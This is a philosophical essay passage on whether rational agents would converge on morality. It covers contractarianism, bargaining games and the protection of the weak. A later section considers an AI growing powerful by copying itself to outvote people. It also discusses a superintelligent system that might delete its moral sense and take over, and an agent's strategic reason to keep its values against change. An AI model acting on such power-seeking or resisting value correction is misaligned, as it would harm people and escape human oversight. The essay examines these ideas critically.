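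If the newcomer drinks a whole bottle of rum at noon, she will be unable to navigate or plan that evening, so what she can do in the evening depends on what she wants at noon. If she stays sober only because she happens not to feel like drinking, her agency is fragile. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must want, as a final end, to keep her capacities and not to interfere with her own later use of them.

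Other people can damage her agency too, by deceiving or injuring her, and she would never have developed it if nobody had looked after her as a child. If they help her and leave her alone only because they happen to want to, her agency is again fragile. It is robust only if she lives among other ideal agents who all want every agent to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. So every possible ideal agent has a desire to help and a desire not to interfere. Since agents can be criticized for lacking these desires, Smith thinks everyone has reason to help and not to interfere, whatever else they want.

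Apart from this, ideal agents can do as they like. Smith says he was wrong to expect them to converge on non-moral ends, because each person decides how to live based on whatever desires she happens to have. The botanist and the tower builder could both be ideal agents. Smith's view is close to the claim that rational agents would converge on social values and nothing else, although the desire not to interfere also covers an agent's own future. Smith includes infants and many animals among those whom people have reason to help, so his theory would also protect the castaway's seabird.

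The difficult step is from the newcomer's own agency to everyone's. Her desire not to interfere protects her neighbours, and she relies on theirs to protect her. With reliably helpful neighbours, her agency might be just as secure if she were willing to deceive them on foggy nights. Smith's definition excludes this by making ideal agents ideal together, but a sceptic can ask why the standard for one agent should be a condition that all agents meet at once. Smith claims only that his account of ideal agents is better than one that allows them to want anything at all, and he postpones the argument that it is the best account.

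David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises a more general problem for theories that derive reasons from what it is to be an agent. Suppose someone shows the newcomer that agents necessarily have a certain aim. She can reply that she is happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent but lacks that aim. She would need a reason to be an agent instead, and the fact that agents have the aim doesn't give her one.

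Defenders of such theories usually answer that she can't avoid being an agent, since asking for reasons and weighing them is already acting as one. That is a fair answer if being an agent requires only having goals and acting on them. But Smith's argument relies on the standard for being an *ideal* agent, and the newcomer can ask for reasons and weigh them without wanting to help her neighbours. She can also admit that she falls short of his standard and ask why that should bother her, just as a tapeworm that could think might admit to being a poor parasite without seeing a reason to improve.

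### Coherent eccentrics and possible minds

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational even if the man had made no factual mistake. If Parfit was right, at least some final ends can be criticised as irrational, which the convergence claim requires.

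Sharon Street disagreed in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own evaluative point of view. This applies even to "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose strange values fit together perfectly. A standard example is a Caligula who wants above all to torture others. If his values were perfectly coherent, Street's view implies that he would have reason to torture. She tries to make this less shocking by considering how different he would have to be from any real person.

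How easily we can identify a mistake depends on the details of the case. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that if the man's preferences change at midnight, he will spend Tuesday regretting his earlier choice, and his earlier selves will be plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer. It is easy to say that something has gone wrong with a man at war with himself. A man who doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even when Tuesday comes is stranger, but it is harder to say what mistake he is making.

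Street's position gives defenders of convergence limited support. A real person who enjoys cruelty usually also wants friends and resents cruelty to himself, so becoming more coherent might make him kinder. But this would depend on what he already cared about. The newcomer can be a counterexample without being anything like Caligula, because her preference for her own comfort can be fully coherent.

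The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general argument in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), to which the 2013 post with the similar title was responding. A mind is a physical system, and for any system that accepts an argument, someone could in principle build another that rejects it. Yudkowsky considers every mind whose design would fit in a trillion bits. There are up to 2 to the power of a trillion of these, and the claim that all of them would accept a particular argument is false if even one would reject it.

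Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the tower builder could become far more intelligent than any human and still want nothing but a taller tower. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Parfit's Tuesday case to challenge the thesis, while allowing that the thesis may be true. Someone could argue that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that agony on Tuesday is as bad as agony on Wednesday, and perhaps that another person's agony is as bad as its own. But Bostrom had used the same case to argue the opposite, that the man in it could still be excellent at planning. The two papers seem to describe different abilities, much as PrawnOfFate and the critics did when they argued about what is "rational".

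PrawnOfFate's weaker claim, that most rational minds would converge, survives Yudkowsky's argument, since even a billion dissenting minds could still be a minority. But the claim is hard to assess without some way of counting minds. Nearly all strings of a trillion bits don't describe a mind, and there is no obvious way to weight the ones that do. We could count only minds that come to exist, but then the answer depends on what produces them. If most minds evolve in animals whose parents raise them in groups, most may well care about their companions. This would be a kind of convergence, but we would have reason to credit rationality for it only if the better reasoners among them also cared more, and if the same was true of minds with very different origins.

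### Interest in moral questions

The defender in the 2013 threads narrowed the claim in another way, to agents interested in settling moral questions. The critic called this circular, because it seemed to limit the claim to agents who already agree about morality.

As stated, the charge is too quick, because being interested in a question doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer. We expect mathematicians to agree about whether there is a largest prime number, and it is no objection that people with no interest in prime numbers never think about it. Similarly, it would be impressive if agents with no moral views in common all became curious about morality and reached the same conclusions.

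Mathematicians agree partly because they accept the same axioms and rules of proof. When they choose different axioms, as they do in different geometries, they can still agree about what follows from each set. The three strangers could likewise agree about what follows from the rule "divide every catch equally". An anthropologist who had no intention of sharing anything could agree with them about that too. To reach moral agreement, the strangers would also have to agree about which rule to start from.

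A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent desires as among fully coherent a priori beliefs (a priori beliefs are those that people can justify without observation). Coherence alone doesn't guarantee agreement in either case, but arithmetic has an advantage that morality seems to lack, which is that agents with almost any final end have a reason to get it right. If the newcomer thinks that seven boats with twenty fish each have caught 120 fish, being wrong by twenty will upset her plans whether she wants comfort, seaweed or shells. An agent who doesn't care about her neighbours has no similar reason to work out what she owes them, as long as she can predict what they will do.

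An agent can also be interested in a moral question without being willing to act on the answer. If the defender's agents are merely curious, the restriction isn't circular, but it could lead only to shared belief. If they want to settle their disputes on terms that everyone could accept, they will probably change their conduct too, but then they are reasonable from the start. The critic is therefore right that the restriction is circular for the second kind of agent, which is the kind premise 4 requires.

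Forethought sees a similar difficulty whichever theory of morality is true. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, people who reflect for long enough are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but those beliefs may seem so alien that few people want to act on them. Some might even avoid learning the truth in case it motivated them to act on it. If what is right for each person depends instead on what she would want after reflection, she is more likely to care about the answer, but different people are less likely to reach the same answer.

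### Things that are useful for almost anything

To assess whether rational agents would converge *only* on social values, we can consider Bostrom's argument that agents with very different final ends would tend to want many of the same means. The newcomer, the botanist and the tower builder all have reason to stay alive and to own a sound boat. The table compares some of these means with cooperation.

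| What an agent wants | Why it serves most ends | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| To stay alive | Dead people finish no catalogues | When dying serves the end better, as when a parent dies to save a child |
| Boats, tools and food | Nearly every project uses some | When getting more costs more than it brings in |
| True beliefs | Plans based on mistakes tend to fail | When finding out takes more effort than the answer is worth |
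| Other people's cooperation | They can do things the agent can't do alone | When the agent can manage without them or cheat them unnoticed |

Cooperation seems useful to rational agents in much the same way as survival, resources and true belief, which is a problem for the claim that such agents would converge on social values and nothing else. If wanting something as a means counts as convergence, they would converge on all four, and the claim is false. If the claim is about final ends, the other three are no longer obvious counterexamples, but cooperation's usefulness doesn't show that anyone would want it for its own sake. A defender of the claim needs a reason why rational agents would treat cooperation, but not the other three, as an end. Smith's later argument tries to give one, so the claim depends heavily on whether that argument works.

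Agreement about means can also disappear when people get more of what they want. Forethought gives the example of two theories of well-being, one that values pleasure and another that values satisfied preferences. Both support curing diseases, since sick people tend to have less of either. But once people are as healthy as they want to be, someone who values only pleasure might aim for endless undifferentiated bliss, which someone who values satisfied preferences might regard as almost worthless.

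Another item on Bostrom's list counts against premise 4. An agent usually has reason to keep its present final ends, because its future self will pursue whatever it wants then. If the tower builder came to care about the islanders, he would spend some of his days feeding them, and the tower would be shorter. He therefore has a strategic reason to avoid becoming more moral, unless the islanders are good at spotting people who only pretend to care.

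### Dividing ten units of fish

Even if all rational agents want to reach agreements with each other, they might still disagree about the terms. In a simple game that goes back to Nash, two agents have 10 units to divide, and each states a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

| A demands | B demands | They get | Could either do better by changing only their own demand? |
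|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 and 5 | No |
| 9 | 1 | 9 and 1 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 | Yes, by asking for 6 |
| 7 | 5 | Nothing | Yes, A by asking for 5 or B by asking for 3 |
| 10 | 10 | Nothing | No |

Every exact division is an equilibrium. If A demands *x* and B demands 10 − *x*, A would get fewer units by asking for less and nothing by asking for more, and the same is true of B. So if B expects A to demand 9, the best B can do is ask for 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand everything and get nothing, because neither can gain by backing down alone. As with the lopsided bargains in repeated games, an arrangement can be stable without being fair.

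Thinking as a team won't necessarily help, because every exact division adds up to 10, so a team that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one to another. Most people would probably choose 5 each, which is simple and treats both players alike. But the players may differ in what they could get without a deal. Suppose A could catch 4 units alone and B couldn't catch any. Nash proposed the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains from the deal. If A gets *x*, the product is (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 7. So Nash's solution gives A 7 and B 3, while someone who believes in equal shares would still give each player 5, and someone who thinks fish should go to the hungriest might give B more.

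If A insists on 7 because of Nash's argument and B insists on 5 because of equality, there is no deal, and B gets nothing. Both wanted to agree, and both were using a principle that an intelligent person could defend. Smith accepts a version of this point. The reasons to help and not to interfere are too vague to settle most practical questions, so he expects people to need social rules that make those reasons more precise.

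People with different final ends can sometimes avoid the problem by trading. Forethought imagines one group that wants the kind of flourishing most people would recognise, and another that wants the greatest possible total of well-being. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets all the other galaxies within reach, each may get nearly everything it wants. The two groups converge on an arrangement without either giving up its view of what is ultimately good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement and trade than from nearly everyone coming to share the correct values.

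### Convergence as a guessing game

Some games with many equilibria have an answer that stands out. Two people who have to meet in a city but can't contact each other may both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling made such cases famous, and people now call the obvious answer a Schelling point.

In 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this idea to morality. He imagines asking beings from all over the cosmos whether stealing is good or bad, when each is trying to give the same answer as the others. He thinks the most common answer would be that stealing is bad. Any agent that lasts has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and it lasts only if other things mostly respect that boundary. Stealing means taking something from inside someone else's boundary, so a rule against it is simple enough for very different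 beings to think of.

A critic replied that stealing may be an important idea only for creatures like us. Members of a civilisation that could easily replace any damaged agent with a fresh copy might hardly ever think about stealing. Critch answered that this question can have an answer even if real beings aren't asking it, since the wish to agree is part of the thought experiment.

If Critch is right, he has found convergence on a belief about which rule stands out. He distinguishes beings who recognise this rule from those who endorse it and those who follow it. He recalls that in communities where he grew up, everyone knew the expected answer about premarital sex was that it was bad, though most people were having it. Similarly, the newcomer could win Critch's guessing game every time and still take thirty fish. A rule against stealing also doesn't determine how many of the lagoon's fish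 are hers to begin with, a question the division game leaves open.

Others doubt that there is any single morality for rational agents to find. In 2025, a group of AI researchers rejected what they called the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents would end up agreeing on one ethics under ideal conditions. In their theory, conventions, norms and institutions shape what people want, so people don't arrive in society with fixed values. From inside a culture, important rules are also hard to tell from silly ones, because people punish violations of both in much the same way.

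If the researchers are right, ten years on the island could well change the newcomer's final ends, but ten years on a different island would have given her different ones. They defend their theory mainly as a more useful model of human behaviour than one that takes preferences as given. That defence doesn't rule out people correcting some of their culture's values by reasoning about them, so it gives us more reason to doubt that we would recognise convergence if it happened than to reject it in principle.

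### Societies of language-model agents

PrawnOfFate thought it would be relevant whether members of an artificial society developed ethics unprompted. Researchers can now build small societies of agents that run on language models. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob each other and have children. The researchers gave every agent the goal of surviving and reproducing, along with one of four moral types: some agents cared only about themselves, some about their relatives, some about anyone who cared about others in return, and some about everyone.

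Over 20 runs in four settings, agents who cared about everyone and agents who cared about others who returned their concern had the most stable outcomes. Selfish agents did badly. Which type did best depended partly on how hard it was for agents to judge each other's character, which they sometimes had to infer from behaviour.

These results fit the idea that caring about others can benefit an agent, but the selfish agents had a particular handicap. Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as ones that have children but give them no care, and newborns in the simulation were so weak that they usually needed someone to feed them. Selfish agents may therefore have died out partly because they neglected their children, not only because they treated their neighbours badly. A selfish adult who looked after her own children would have been closer to the newcomer, but the researchers classified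 such agents as caring about relatives.

The experiment also didn't test convergence. No agent reasoned its way to a new moral type, because the researchers assigned the types in the agents' instructions and children inherited them from their parents. Zhou and colleagues say that individual agents were following instructions and that their study examined which type would dominate the population.

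An experimenter could leave the types out and see what the agents did, which would be closer to what PrawnOfFate had in mind. But even if all the agents started sharing food and condemning thieves, we couldn't conclude that rationality had led them to it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including fables, sermons and court judgements, so the same training that taught the agents to reason would also have taught them what people think of thieves.

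## What binds the powerful, and what protects those who cannot reciprocate?

Whatever rational agents might come to value, the newcomer has a practical reason to keep the catch limit, because her neighbours can refuse to crew her boat, cut her nets or drive her off the island if she breaks it. Suppose she had arrived instead with a rifle, ammunition and two loyal brothers to keep watch while she slept. She could then take a hundred fish a day in full view of the islanders. She might still want a catch limit, since an empty lagoon would be no use to her, but she would want it to apply only to everyone else.

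### Why equality matters

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes assumes that nobody is in this position for long. He grants that some people are stronger or quicker-witted than others, but he thinks the differences matter little because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. On the island, someone could poison the newcomer's soup, or one of her brothers could change sides.

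Because people are roughly equal, life without rules is dangerous for everyone, so everyone has a reason to want rules. Hobbes's second law of nature tells a person to give up his right to do whatever he likes, provided that others give up theirs, and to keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against him. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his right, since he would only make himself their prey. But someone with nothing to fear from the others would have no reason to give it up either, because he already has the safety they would offer in return.

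Hobbes accepted this consequence. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a later chapter of the same book, he writes that if there had been a man of irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everybody at his own discretion. Hobbes uses the point to explain God's right to rule, which he derives from God's power and not from people's gratitude to their creator. He doesn't seem to think that any human king is in God's position, since the same chapter lists rebellion as the natural punishment for princes who govern negligently. So he can warn an ordinary tyrant much as he warned the Foole. But the warning depends on how easily people can kill one another, which is a fact about human bodies and weapons, and another agent might reason just as well and be much harder to kill.

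In *Of Justice*, the third section of his second *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment, however badly people provoked them. He thinks the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people wouldn't, strictly speaking, owe them justice. The creatures couldn't own anything, because they would have to hand over whatever people wanted. Nor would the two groups form a society, which in Hume's view "supposes a degree of equality".

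This follows from Hume's general view that justice gets all its merit from being useful. He says that rules of property would be "totally useless" between such unequal parties. The rules would be extremely useful to the creatures, so Hume presumably means that they would be useless to the people who had to follow them. If so, he is measuring usefulness from the stronger side.

Hume applies the idea to animals, which he says are plainly in this position. In many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery, although Hume thought that women could commonly win a share of society's rights through charm and social skill. Europeans, he says, were "tempted" to imagine that American Indians were in the same position as animals, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them. The word "tempted" suggests that the Europeans had exaggerated their own superiority.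 That seems the wrong thing to blame them for, because if they had been as superior as they thought, Hume's theory would imply that they did the Indians no injustice, however inhumane they were.

Hume's creatures are therefore protected only by the newcomer's humanity. She may put her rifle away if she is kind, but kindness is a feeling she might lack, and the argument from social rationality was supposed to work without it.

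### A hundred men of unequal strength

In *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander considers an oppressive king. Contractualists, as Alexander describes them, try to derive morality from an agreement that even selfish people would sign, because each would gain at least as much from other people's restraint as he lost through his own. A king wouldn't sign it, because he can oppress a great many people and hardly anyone can oppress him. Behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows his own place in society, he would reject oppression like everyone else. But an actual king knows his place and would like to continue oppressing people.

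Alexander's repair is to offer different rules to people of different strength. He imagines a hundred men, Mr. 1 to Mr. 100, each of whom can beat anyone with a lower number at no risk to himself. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger man sometimes oppresses the weaker. A god enforces whatever agreements they sign, so nobody has to worry about cheats. Suppose that an act of oppression gains the oppressor 1 unit and costs the victim *k* units. If each man meets each of the others once, Mr. *n* will be the stronger man in *n* − 1 meetings and the weaker in 100 − *n*. A ban on this kind of oppression, if everyone kept it, would leave him better off when

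*k*(100 − *n*) > *n* − 1.

| | Men he can oppress | Men who can oppress him | He favours a ban if the victim's loss, as a multiple of the oppressor's gain, is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. 25 | 24 | 75 | 0.32 |
| Mr. 50 | 49 | 50 | 0.98 |
| Mr. 75 | 74 | 25 | 2.96 |
| Mr. 99 | 98 | 1 | 98 |
| Mr. 100 | 99 | 0 | No multiple is high enough |

(Alexander's own figures are slightly rounder, which makes no difference to the argument.)

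Half the men would ban simple theft, in which the thief gains exactly what the victim loses. All but Mr. 100 would ban breaking someone's ribs to relieve a bad mood, if that hurts the victim a hundred times as much as it pleases the attacker. Alexander thus arrives at a series of agreements, each covering a different ratio of harm to gain. Mr. 1 signs all of them, Mr. 99 signs only the one against the most wasteful cruelty, and Mr. 100 signs none. Alexander finds parts of this repugnant, because the strongest men would live by the lowest standards. He also thinks it resembles real life. He once worked for a doctor who regularly left him waiting for an hour so that the doctor himself never had to wait.

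He then shows that the ladder collapses. Mr. 50 would like a ban on theft, but he can work out that Mr. 51 to Mr. 100 will refuse to sign it. They are the only men who could rob him, so he refuses too, because signing would mean giving up robbing 49 people and getting nothing in return. Mr. 49 then has no protection to gain either, so he also refuses, and the same reasoning continues down to Mr. 2. The rule against breaking ribs fails in the same way, since Mr. 99 wanted it only as protection from Mr. 100.

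Alexander calls this a stupid result. He compares it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where the expectation of defection in that round leads players to defect in every earlier one. He hopes there is some superrational basis on which everyone could keep to a few basic rules. The comparison is misleading in one respect. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas Mr. 100 is better off if nobody signs than if everybody does. Even if his choice determined everyone else's, he would not sign. Once he stays out, Mr. 99 is in the same position towards the men below him.

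Alexander mentions three variations without working them out. In one, strength only makes victory more likely, and a man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the combined strength of both men. Suppose every meeting leads to a fight and the winner oppresses the loser. Mr. 100 then loses about 31% of the time, so he would favour a ban on any oppression that costs the victim more than about 2.3 times what the oppressor gains, and so would everyone weaker. This agreement doesn't unravel from the top, because Mr. 100 now needs the others to sign.

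But it holds only if he can't choose his fights. If he can, he will attack only men much weaker than himself. Nobody who works out the odds will attack him, at least where the loser loses as much as the winner gains, so he again does better without the rule. The weak could give him a reason to accept it only if they could strike first with a good chance of success, as Hobbes's secret plots allow them to do.

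In another variation, each man agrees to respect those below him if the men above him do the same. This fails because Mr. 100 has no one above him to be protected from. The last variation allows coalitions, and Alexander thinks it is among the most important in practice. Kings behave better when their subjects might overthrow them, and some governments have introduced welfare programmes to make the poor less likely to revolt. But strong men can also form coalitions and oppress the weak more efficiently.

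In the basic model, the men can offer each other only restraint. If they could also pay, even Mr. 100 would have a reason to stop breaking ribs. A beating worth 1 unit to him does 100 units of harm to his victim, so both gain if the victim pays him 50 to go away. This bargain is strategically rational for both and reduces violence, but it is also a protection racket. An agent that already knows it is king therefore has no reason to accept Alexander's agreement unless others can hurt it or buy it off.

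### More power than a citizen

In the 2013 forum threads, the participant who named average power as a missing condition for needing morality was thinking partly of artificial agents. They argued that almost any agent living in a modern liberal society would adopt something like its rules, which exist to help people with very different values get along when nobody is strong enough to declare himself king. But an AI's power might not stay average for long, even without a sudden leap in intelligence. It could earn money, buy computing resources and run copies of itself, and the copies could earn more money and perhaps vote. If the island decided by majority and had ten other voters, a newcomer with ten copies of herself could repeal the catch limit without threatening anybody.

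Another participant replied that this assumed nobody really values morality and people only play along because they have to. The critic answered that liberal rules are a code for keeping the peace among people who disagree about morality, not the morality most people believe in. The critic added that humans follow this code partly because they are biased towards cooperation, and that an AI need not share that bias. The participant then suggested taking AIs from simulated societies that hadn't descended into mass slaughter. The critic thought such AIs might blame humans for deciding which societies survived.

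The first reply is right that most people care about morality. But the argument from social rationality works only if reasoning and social life produce that concern, and the reply doesn't show that they do. The simulations would select agents that behaved peacefully among rivals of similar strength. An agent that kept the peace only because its rivals could retaliate would be selected as easily as one that cared about them.

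In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) defends a more careful version of the optimistic view. She argues that artificial agents could adopt norms like ours for the same reason humans did, because such norms are stable strategies for cooperation and survival. A group with no rule against killing its own members is likely to die out, whether they are human or artificial. Her condition is that the agents live in a society where cooperation remains mutually beneficial. She acknowledges that a superintelligent system that could rewrite itself might delete its moral sense once it no longer needed people, and then take over.

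Her first answer is a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse to take it, even for a reward and even if they knew there would be no consequences. She thinks an AI that wholeheartedly identified with its values would keep them for the same reason. That is plausible, but the tower builder had the same kind of reason not to start caring about the islanders. The thought experiment explains why an agent that already cares might continue to, but not how rationality would make it care in the first place.

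Sekatskaya also argues that even an AI without such values would have reasons to honour a contract with humans. The contract would give it a legal right not to be deleted and ownership of the hardware it runs on. War would be risky, and the AI depends on power grids and supply chains that people maintain. If it tried to seize control, the many other such systems would also have an interest in suppressing it.

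The argument from dependence works only while the dependence lasts, and Sekatskaya allows that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical operations. Mutual policing is a new form of Hobbes's confederacy. It might well protect the systems from each other, but it is less clear why it would protect people. By Hume's day, European states had long been strong enough to keep one another in check, and this did little to protect the American Indians.

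More speculatively, Vallstrom expects AIs that are subject to evolution to face the same pressure to cooperate as living things (*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, 2026). He adds that giving away the same amount reduces an agent's well-being less as the agent gets richer. For example, if well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth and someone with 100 units gives 1 unit to someone with only 1, the giver's well-being falls by about 0.01 and the recipient's rises by about 0.69, nearly seventy times as much.

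An agent that would lose little by sharing still needs a reason to share. In Vallstrom's main example, a hunter shares a large haul with an unlucky neighbour, and when her own luck turns, the neighbour feeds her. An agent that never had bad luck would lose very little by sharing but would get nothing back. Sharing can also be a larger loss, because some ends don't have diminishing returns. The tower builder's thousandth shell adds as much height as his first. The evidence Vallstrom cites about people is mixed. In one study, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, but players in dictator games tend to give away a smaller share when there is more to divide.

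### Those with little to offer

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that his theory excludes those who bring nothing to a bargain. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He also accepted that when people are unequal, one side may benefit most by coercing the other, and that his theory then gives that side no reason to refrain. He allowed that we may condemn such coercion, but thought we can appeal to a rationally grounded morality in doing so only where both sides stand to benefit.

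Eggers, in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism*, argues that it is a misunderstanding to think contractarians exclude these groups because they can't sign a contract, since Gauthier and other modern contractarians rely on a purely hypothetical agreement. Healthy adults haven't signed anything either, so a baby's inability to sign doesn't settle whether the agreement covers it. Eggers is right about that, but Gauthier excluded people because the others wouldn't gain by offering them terms, and this is as true of a hypothetical bargain as of a real one.

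Being useful earns an agent a place in the bargain only if the agent can withhold something that the other side can't simply take. A carthorse may do more work than the man who leads it, but its owner can get that work without its agreement. The same has been true of many slaves.

Allen Buchanan's *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) criticises theories of justice as reciprocity, which give rights only to those who can contribute to a cooperative scheme. In the self-interested version he finds in Gauthier, rights depend on strategic capacities, meaning a person's ability to help or harm others. Buchanan prefers subject-centred justice, which bases rights on features of the individual, such as her needs, whether or not she is useful to anyone. One of his objections to justice as reciprocity is that how much a person can contribute depends on the scheme, and people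 can choose between schemes.

Suppose a deaf man wants to join a crew that communicates by shouting. He would be a danger to the boat, but if the crew signalled by tugging on a rope, he could work as well as anyone. Reciprocity implies that he has no claim under the shouting scheme and a full claim under the rope scheme, but it doesn't determine which scheme the crew ought to have. Purely strategic crew members can still decide by their own gain. If they would lose 4 units a season by learning the signals and gain 6 from his work, they should learn. If they would gain only 3, they should go on shouting, even if he starves. Anyone who thinks they owe him more is relying on something besides mutual advantage.

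Buchanan's point about schemes doesn't apply to people who couldn't contribute under any arrangement. To cover them, he needs the subject-centred view itself, which a strategically rational agent can reject without being mistaken about her own interests.

### Bringing the excluded back in

Future generations have even less bargaining power, because people alive today can ruin their lives and they can do nothing in return. Gauthier's answer was that generations overlap. An old islander needs help from young ones, who will want a healthy lagoon in forty years' time, partly so that they can offer something to the people who look after them then. Each generation therefore has reason to deal fairly with the next. This argument relies only on strategic rationality, and it works fairly well for a lagoon, which everybody uses all the time, but less well for a sunken ship that will begin to leak poison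 in two hundred years. Nobody who bargains with today's islanders will be alive then, so the argument holds only if each generation expects the next to penalise it for leaving a danger that neither will live to see.

Contractarians could also appoint trustees to speak for those who can't speak for themselves. Peter Carruthers explains why this is difficult in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue* (1992), where he assumes for simplicity that no animals are rational agents. Even behind Rawls's veil, rational agents choose the rules. His teaching notes, *Contractualism on animals (1)*, reach the same result for Scanlon's version. People who want to reach a free agreement, and who bring no prior moral beliefs about animals, won't agree to give animals basic rights. On this view, anyone who appoints a trustee for a seabird has already assumed that the bird's interests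 count.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross makes the opposite complaint, that all the well-known social contract theories beg the question against animals. Both complaints seem fair. Before the bargaining starts, somebody has to decide whose interests the bargainers will represent, and this is already a moral decision. In a purely strategic bargain, the decision hardly matters, because the bird's trustee would have nothing to trade. If the others listen to him anyway, they must already be reasonable or kind.

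Affection gives the weak a better chance of protection. If a couple on the island love their severely disabled daughter, they will insist on a rule that protects her, and neighbours who need the couple's help will accept it even if they don't care about her. But her safety then depends on her parents' power, and an orphan whom nobody loves gets no protection. Cruel feelings also affect bargains. If someone enjoys tormenting seabirds, the others may have to offer him something to stop. Social rationality can turn the parents' love into a rule that binds everyone, but it takes the love as given.

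Self-interest can lead people to protect some of those who cannot reciprocate, even without affection. A healthy islander might lose a leg in the next storm, so she has reason to support a rule that feeds people who can't fish. This kind of insurance requires only strategic rationality, and it could cover a large share of real disabilities. It doesn't cover people disabled from birth, because nobody negotiating the rule can become one of them.

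Carruthers argues indirectly for including people with severe mental disabilities. There is no sharp line between them and healthy adults, so a society that tried to draw one would invite abuse, and people it first protected might later be excluded. The line between humans and animals is much clearer, so he thinks contractors can safely leave animals out. Norcross denies that social contract theory can justify treating a human and an animal differently when they have similar mental capacities.

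The argument from abuse relies on social rationality alone, but it protects disabled people for everyone else's sake, and only where excluding them would endanger others. If the islanders had abandoned disabled infants for centuries without ever extending the practice to anyone else, fear of abuse would give them no reason to stop.

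## Can a morality that regulates a society well still be wrong?

An island could abandon disabled infants for centuries and still be peaceful and well fed. Its people might keep their promises, obey fishing limits and settle disputes without bloodshed, and abandoning the infants might save food in bad winters. If a morality is any system that regulates a society's conduct, this island has a good one. Yet most people would say that it has at least one terrible rule, and that an islander who hid a baby from her neighbours would be acting well.

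If they are right, the argument from social rationality has a problem even when it succeeds, because a newcomer who learns to comply with the island's code, or even to love it, hasn't necessarily moved toward morality.

This objection came up in the 2013 forum threads after one participant said that people hold each other morally accountable, and that nobody can escape this by saying he doesn't play that game. A critic answered that morality would then be whatever rules the people around you care about enough to punish you for breaking. The participant replied by asking whether the British were right to imprison Gandhi.

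If the critic's description were a definition of morality, it would be a contradiction to say that the British punished Gandhi for breaking their rules but he was in the right. But even people who think he was wrong can understand that claim, so it isn't a contradiction. Someone else on the forum suggested that people say such things when the authorities punish a member of their own group. That may explain how nations choose their heroes, but some British people took Gandhi's side too.

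The participant also pointed out that societies sometimes replace their moralities with better ones. If a society's current moral code determines what is right, reformers are wrong until they succeed, and giving up slavery is merely a change of rules, like Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967.

A defender of the social regulation thesis can account for some reformers. A biologist who shows that the catch limit is too high is criticising the code for regulating badly. But other reformers attack arrangements that work smoothly, and they often make a society less orderly, at least for a while, so they are wrong if keeping order is the test.

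### A society united by cruelty

In another exchange, a critic imagined a society with two factions, A with 999,999 members and B with 1,000. Everyone in A has a very mild preference for torturing the members of B, and everyone in B has a very strong preference against it. Members of A bond through the torture, and their shared hatred of B holds the society together.

Suppose each member of A gains 0.01 units from the practice and each member of B loses 9. The total effect is

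999,999 × 0.01 − 1,000 × 9 = 9,999.99 − 9,000 = 999.99.

So the practice satisfies people's preferences better, in total, than ending it would. A loss of 9 may seem far too small for torture, and with these numbers a loss of 10 would reverse the result. But the loss could be larger if the majority were larger or the victims fewer. If A tormented only one person, total satisfaction would still be higher with the practice as long as the victim lost less than 9,999.99 units, nearly a million times what each member of A gains.

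The practice also keeps order. The members of B are too few to rebel, and without a common enemy the members of A might turn on each other. A code that permits the torture seems to serve the function of morality well, whether that function is to resolve conflicts between preferences or to hold a society together.

The critic would have stopped the torture without deliberating. The defender replied that this assumes the critic's instincts outrank every other consideration, and that utilitarians could still converge on an answer by adding up preferences. That is true, but if rational agents converged on permitting torture, few people would take this as a sign that reason leads to morality.

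One better reply for the defender is that the society could find another way to bond. If a harvest festival gave each member of A 0.001 units, a tenth of what they get from the torture, and left B alone, the total would be 999.999, which is slightly higher. Adding up preferences therefore makes the torture wrong whenever there is a harmless substitute at least a tenth as enjoyable, and in real life there almost always would be. But the torture is then wrong only because a substitute would produce a higher total, so it would be right if festivals bored the members of A.

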